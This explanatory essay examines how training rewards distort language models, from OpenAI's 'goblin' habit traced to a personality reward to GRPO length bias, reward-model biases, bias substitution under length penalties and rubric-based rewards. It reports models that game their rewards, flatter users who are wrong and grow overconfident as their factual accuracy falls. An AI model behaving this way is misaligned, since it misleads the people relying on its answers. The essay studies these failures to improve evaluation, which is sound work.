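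The playful instructions could explain part of that difference, so OpenAI also examined the training. It compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin" and checked how each reward had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to answers containing those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. That figure shows how widespread the bias was, not how much the words raised the scores.

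The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without them. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions with and without the instructions during training, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. Reinforcement learning had made the model more likely to use words like "goblin" in general.

The habit could then spread further if developers trained a later model on the rewarded answers, because that model would learn the word as part of normal writing. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were appropriate.

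OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy option. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes an instruction that OpenAI added to its coding tool, Codex, never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction suppressed the words without removing the learned habit.

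The Decoder described the faulty reward as one meant to flag good answers, but OpenAI said it was meant to encourage a personality. Playful metaphors may be just what such a reward should favor. The mistake was to reward one kind of metaphor so consistently that the model overused it.

This is unusually good evidence for a reward-model artifact, since OpenAI could inspect the rewards, the training data and the finished models. It is not complete proof, because OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a model trained without the Nerdy reward and says only that the evidence taken together suggests the habit spread from there.

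None of OpenAI's evaluations had detected the problem. The company notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, so a grader would have had little reason to mark an answer down for it. Users' complaints led to the first check, and employees noticed the creatures again when they tested GPT-5.5. Once somebody had suggested the word, OpenAI could count it. A repeated plot or way of arguing is much harder to count, because it can be worded differently each time.

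## 2026: How a claimed gain is tested, and what the tests miss

A test of a claimed gain measures only what its designers thought to look for, as OpenAI's count of goblins did. An evaluator can still separate many real gains from changes in style by combining several tests. Researchers also learned more in 2026 about how such tests fail.

### Answers a program can check

The most direct evidence of a capability gain is more correct answers on tasks that a program can mark. But a company may train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index so that 60% of it comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers, the first time such tests have made up a majority.

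An evaluator can also compare scores on public and private questions from the same test, since a model that has trained on the public ones should do better on them. When Artificial Analysis did this for 86 models on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991. The models scored an average of 0.2 points lower on the public questions, so they showed no general sign of such an advantage.

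Some valuable work has no simple answer key. FrontierCode 2.0, which counts for 15% of the new index, grades a software change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. This standard is closer to what a programmer needs than passing a few automatic tests, but it makes the score depend on judgment again.

### Longer answers without a reward model

Counting correct answers can also help settle arguments about length. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced R1-Zero, which it had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers. DeepSeek used a program, not a learned reward model, to reward R1-Zero for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

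During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began revisiting its own steps. DeepSeek presented this as a model learning to think longer, and many accounts reported it as emerging reasoning. The model also made a real gain in accuracy, from 15.6% to 71.0%, on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students.

In March 2025, Zichen Liu, Changyu Chen and colleagues argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that part of the growth in length came from the training formula. DeepSeek had used an algorithm called GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question. In simplified form, GRPO works out how strongly to encourage or discourage each token like this:

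advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

weight per token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

Suppose half the answers in a group are right and earn 1, and the other half earn 0. The average and the standard deviation are then both 0.5, so every right answer has an advantage of 1 and every wrong one has −1:

| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|
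| Right, 200 tokens | +1 | +0.005 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1 | −0.0005 |

Each token of the long wrong answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token of the short one. Over many rounds, this makes wrong answers longer. Among right answers, the formula favors short ones, so it can't explain why a right answer would get longer.

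To separate the two effects, the researchers removed both divisions from the formula and trained smaller models with and without the change. Accuracy was about the same either way, but wrong answers stayed much shorter under the new formula, so the extra length had not improved accuracy. They also found that DeepSeek's base model produced some of the self-checking remarks before any reinforcement learning.

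They did not retrain R1-Zero, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of its growth in length came from the formula. Some of the extra length probably helped, since writing out intermediate steps often lets a model solve problems it would otherwise miss. The rest was an artifact of training, but no reward model had learned to prefer long answers, so it was not a reward-model artifact.

### Pairs of answers that differ in one feature

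Most requests to a chatbot have no answer key, so researchers also test the reward models that score the answers. They often use pairs of answers that differ in a single feature, such as bold type in *From Lists to Emojis*. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, built such pairs from questions with known answers, so they could see when a bias toward some feature leads a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one.

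They tested five reward models. Three were Skywork models, including one that led RewardBench2, a standard benchmark for reward models. The others were a recent model from AllenAI and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa.

To test the effect of length, the researchers used school mathematics problems. They had a language model attempt each problem 100 times, then picked one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. Next, they had the model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one as often with the expanded version as with the original.

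None of the five did. The DeBERTa model chose the correct solution no more often than chance when that solution was short, but much more often when it was long. Several of the newer models did the opposite and sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a wordy correct one. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

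All five reward models were also biased against expressions of doubt. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should prefer a hedged wrong answer to a confident one, but all five preferred the confident one. When only the correct answer had this phrase, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

For sycophancy, the researchers kept only the questions that each reward model got right on its own, then added a user's suggestion to the prompt. The first column of figures should be 0% and the second 100%:

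| Reward model | Sided with a user who was wrong | Sided with a user who was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

AllenAI's model has a near-perfect score in the last column, but some of that score may come from agreeing with the user, since the model also sided with the user more than half the time when the user was wrong.

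The study also reports a new bias towards or against the styles of particular language models. The researchers took 4,800 answers to real users' prompts and measured how likely each of ten language models was to write them. An answer is close to a model's style if that model is much more likely than the others to write it. The researchers then checked whether such answers got higher or lower rewards.

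The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1. For some combinations of reward model and style it reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, which corresponds to 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranked the answers. So a reward model may score one familiar style higher and another lower. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from matched pairs because the comparison doesn't hold quality fixed. If one model's style is common among better answers, a reward model could score that style higher because the answers are better.

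### Removing a bias from inside the reward model

A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers before turning it into a single score. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists for wordy answers and for concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "length direction". They could then subtract that component from every answer:

h_new = h − α (p · h) p

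Here h is the list of numbers representing the answer, p is the length direction as a unit vector, and α is the strength of the correction. Setting α = 1 completely removes the component of h along p.

Correcting the reward models reduced their biases about length and doubt with little harm to their general accuracy. On RewardBench2, average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction for length. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the share of correct picks rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

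The right value for the strength, α, varied. In another test, the researchers measured how well a reward model's preference for high or low stated confidence tracked whether answers were correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1 but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5.

The method also failed on sycophancy. The researchers could not reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or doing other damage. In these reward models, the signal for agreement seems to overlap with signals that help identify good answers.

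### When a correction creates another problem

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a more general difficulty. Features that reward models overrate tend to occur together. If developers stop rewarding one, the chatbot can still earn reward through the others, and training may push it further toward those features.

A penalty on length also penalizes hedging, because hedges take up words. A chatbot can shorten its answers by cutting repetition or by cutting phrases like "I'm not certain" and "sources differ". Many reward models also score confident answers higher, so cutting hedges may be rewarded both for brevity and for confidence.

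The researchers tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, against the Skywork reward model that led RewardBench2. They used GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ at 8, cutting 30 tokens of caveats raises the reward by 2.4 points, provided the score itself doesn't change. The researchers ran the training four times at each of three settings, 0, 4 and 8. These are the averages at the two extremes:

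| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA questions have short factual answers, which the model has to write itself. The third row gives the chance that the model stated more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that its stated confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, and the researchers found no significant change in sycophancy.

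A company that saw only the first row and the MMLU result could announce that its model was now more concise and just as capable. The other rows show that the model was more confident and much worse at answering factual questions in its own words.

The penalty must have caused these changes, because training without it left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged. A shift towards confidence may not explain the whole result, since stated confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 percentage points. Some of the lost accuracy may come from penalizing length too hard, which Lamparth and colleagues classify separately as overcorrection.

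A penalty on length could also make a chatbot more sycophantic by encouraging it to endorse bad behavior. The researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be at fault in a quarrel. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. However, sycophancy did not increase in the training experiment, which measured it differently.

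### Why an audit of the reward model isn't enough

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. The correction may look perfect on that set, but the chatbot will then write new answers, and training will favor those that earn the most reward.

Developers could train two chatbots against the same corrected reward model, one that initially hedges a lot and one that repeats itself. A length penalty might make the first overconfident by removing its hedges and improve the second by removing its repetition. An audit of the reward model would give the same result in both cases because it doesn't test either chatbot.

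Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting chatbot. The correction works cleanly in the first, helps but increases another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and goes too far and lowers quality in the fourth. Every possible score on the fixed answers is identical across the four cases, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer.

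They also show that a published correction can pass one check and fail another. The method, meant to remove the link between reward and length, reduced their average correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across all AlpacaEval prompts together. But a chatbot's developers choose between answers to the same prompt. When the researchers looked within each prompt, the four leading reward models all gave lower rewards to longer answers after the correction, and for three of them the link was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, one reward model's picks became 3.6 percentage points less accurate after the correction.

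The remedy is to train a chatbot with the corrected reward model, or use it to pick the best of several answers, and then measure the results. The researchers recommend doing this with at least two starting models and reporting correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy together.

Among 30 published works on correcting such biases, they found none that reported enough to show a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. One of the five is the method from *One Bias After Another*, by some of the same researchers, which still helped with four of its five reward models. Twelve others reported better results from the finished chatbot or its selected answers but did not measure what else had changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the quality of those answers. Many of these corrections may well work, but their published results don't rule out that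 a new bias replaced the old one. Even the recommended tests can find only biases that someone has already listed.

### A reward with its parts on show

Developers can also build the reward from separate parts so that they can see what it encourages. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a written statement of how the model should behave. With help from Claude Opus 4.7, they turned it into a rubric of 329 items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. Their experiments used the 89 most relevant items.

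A language model scores an answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. To set the weights, the researchers had a language model rank sets of answers using the constitution as a guide, then found the weights that best predicted its rankings. An ordinary reward model also learns from rankings, but it is hard to tell what it has learned.

Sycophancy is hard to score from one answer, because a chatbot may agree with a user who is right. The grader therefore compares the answer with new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance changes, the model was probably responding to the opinion.

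The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy, even though the rankings were supposed to follow a constitution that discourages it. In an opaque reward model, that incentive could have gone unnoticed until users complained, but here the researchers could correct it directly. If the weight on sycophancy were +0.3, for example, a sycophancy score 2 points higher would add 0.6 to the reward. Capping the weight at zero would remove that bonus, and a negative weight would turn it into a penalty.

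Gaebler and colleagues report that models trained with such a penalty were much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of training. In a separate test with deliberately gender-biased preference data, ordinary reward models largely reproduced the bias, while the rubric-based reward reproduced much less of it.

Constraining one item doesn't prevent the substitution that *Reward Bias Substitution* describes. If warm answers also tend to be sycophantic, a large reward for warmth could bring back some of the sycophancy. The researchers know about this risk and made the rubric broad partly to reduce it. They also trained fairly gently, picking the highest-scoring answer from a set of candidates and teaching the model to imitate it. Heavier optimization might expose weaknesses that this training did not.

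The rubric items also depend on the judge. In these experiments, the researchers used the model they were going to train to score the rubric and rank the answers, so a blind spot could have affected all three steps. A visible weight on "sycophancy" is only useful if the judge can recognize sycophancy.

### Scoring manner by itself

Some evaluators now measure a chatbot's manner in its own right. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. They used 809 measures of specific behaviors and marked each behavior in advance as good or bad for users. A language model then judged whether the chatbot had shown each one.

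The models showed the desirable behaviors in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. The best and worst models differed by 15.9 percentage points on showing desirable behaviors and by 38.6 on avoiding undesirable ones. A single average would have hidden this difference, and the models' ranking changed when the researchers weighted the measures differently.

Human experts reviewed some of the verdicts, and their majority agreed with the automatic judge 83.3% of the time. Because two judges can agree by chance, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa of 0.667 is respectable, but the expert majority still disagreed with about one in six of the reviewed verdicts, which may be wrong.

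Some evaluators also give models personality questionnaires written for people. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this use of tests of the Big Five, a standard set of traits that includes extraversion and agreeableness. A press release that called a new model "more agreeable" based on its questionnaire answers would need evidence that the model also behaves that way in conversation.

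Separate scores for warmth and mathematics can show that a model has become warmer while its mathematical ability stayed the same, which a win rate can't show. They don't determine how warm a chatbot should be.

Blind grading by experts is still the best option for much professional work. It works well when the graders know the subject, have time to check, and rate accuracy separately from their overall preference, as the cancer specialists did in 2024. But graders can still recognize a chatbot's style when the labels are hidden. In the comparison of advice about medicines, the evaluators recognized nearly every chatbot answer.

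### What reporters look up

Journalists rarely have time to run such tests, but they can use other people's results. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave Artificial Analysis' figures for both accuracy and hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 53%, and its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as its predecessor's.

Readers needed both accuracy and hallucination rate to compare how often the models gave false answers. GPT-5.1 had a lower hallucination rate than Gemini, at 81%, but its accuracy was only 39%, so it gave about 49 false answers per 100 questions, compared with Gemini's 41.

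Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* covers the same trade-off for journalists. It explains a set of factuality tests and reports that Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the questions it had to answer from memory. Every model did much better with web search, scoring 60% to 84%, and the piece suggests that newsrooms should probably use search by default. This is mainly advice about choosing an AI tool, but a reporter covering a product launch could also use the point about declined questions.

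Reporters at The Decoder and Gizmodo also read the technical documents and found the sycophancy figures in Grok 4.1's model card. In 2022, however, several outlets described all of InstructGPT as a small model, even though OpenAI's announcement listed the model sizes. These examples don't show how common careful coverage or such mistakes are.

Without a systematic sample of articles about model releases, there is little basis for saying that the press as a whole mistakes preference for capability, or that its coverage has improved. For each article, researchers would record whether it cited a model card or an outside evaluator, whether it named the kind of test behind a claim, and whether the headline overstated the evidence. The sample would need to include routine stories, because articles that people still discuss years later are more likely to be unusually good or unusually bad.

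### Questions to put to an announcement

A reader can get a long way with the announcement, the model card and a few questions:

- How many more tasks does the new model get right? A win rate doesn't answer this, but a test with known answers does, preferably one whose questions the company has never seen. The score should come from the version that customers can use.
- What happens to the lead when the answers have the same length and layout? A length-corrected or style-corrected score gives an estimate. Pairs of answers that differ in only one feature give stronger evidence about what the judge rewards.
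- If the model makes fewer false statements, does it also give as many correct answers as before? If correct answers have fallen, it may just be declining more questions.
- Who judged the answers, and could they have spotted a mistake? Experts who rate accuracy separately provide better evidence than a general preference from people who can't check the facts. If a language model was the judge, the company should say how often it agreed with people who could.
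- If the company says it has fixed a fault, what else did it measure afterwards? A chatbot that is now shorter should also have results for accuracy, confidence and sycophancy, from the finished chatbot and not just from its reward model.
- Has the company reported the model's manner separately from its abilities? "Warmer and smarter" is two claims, and a test of warmth is evidence for only one of them.
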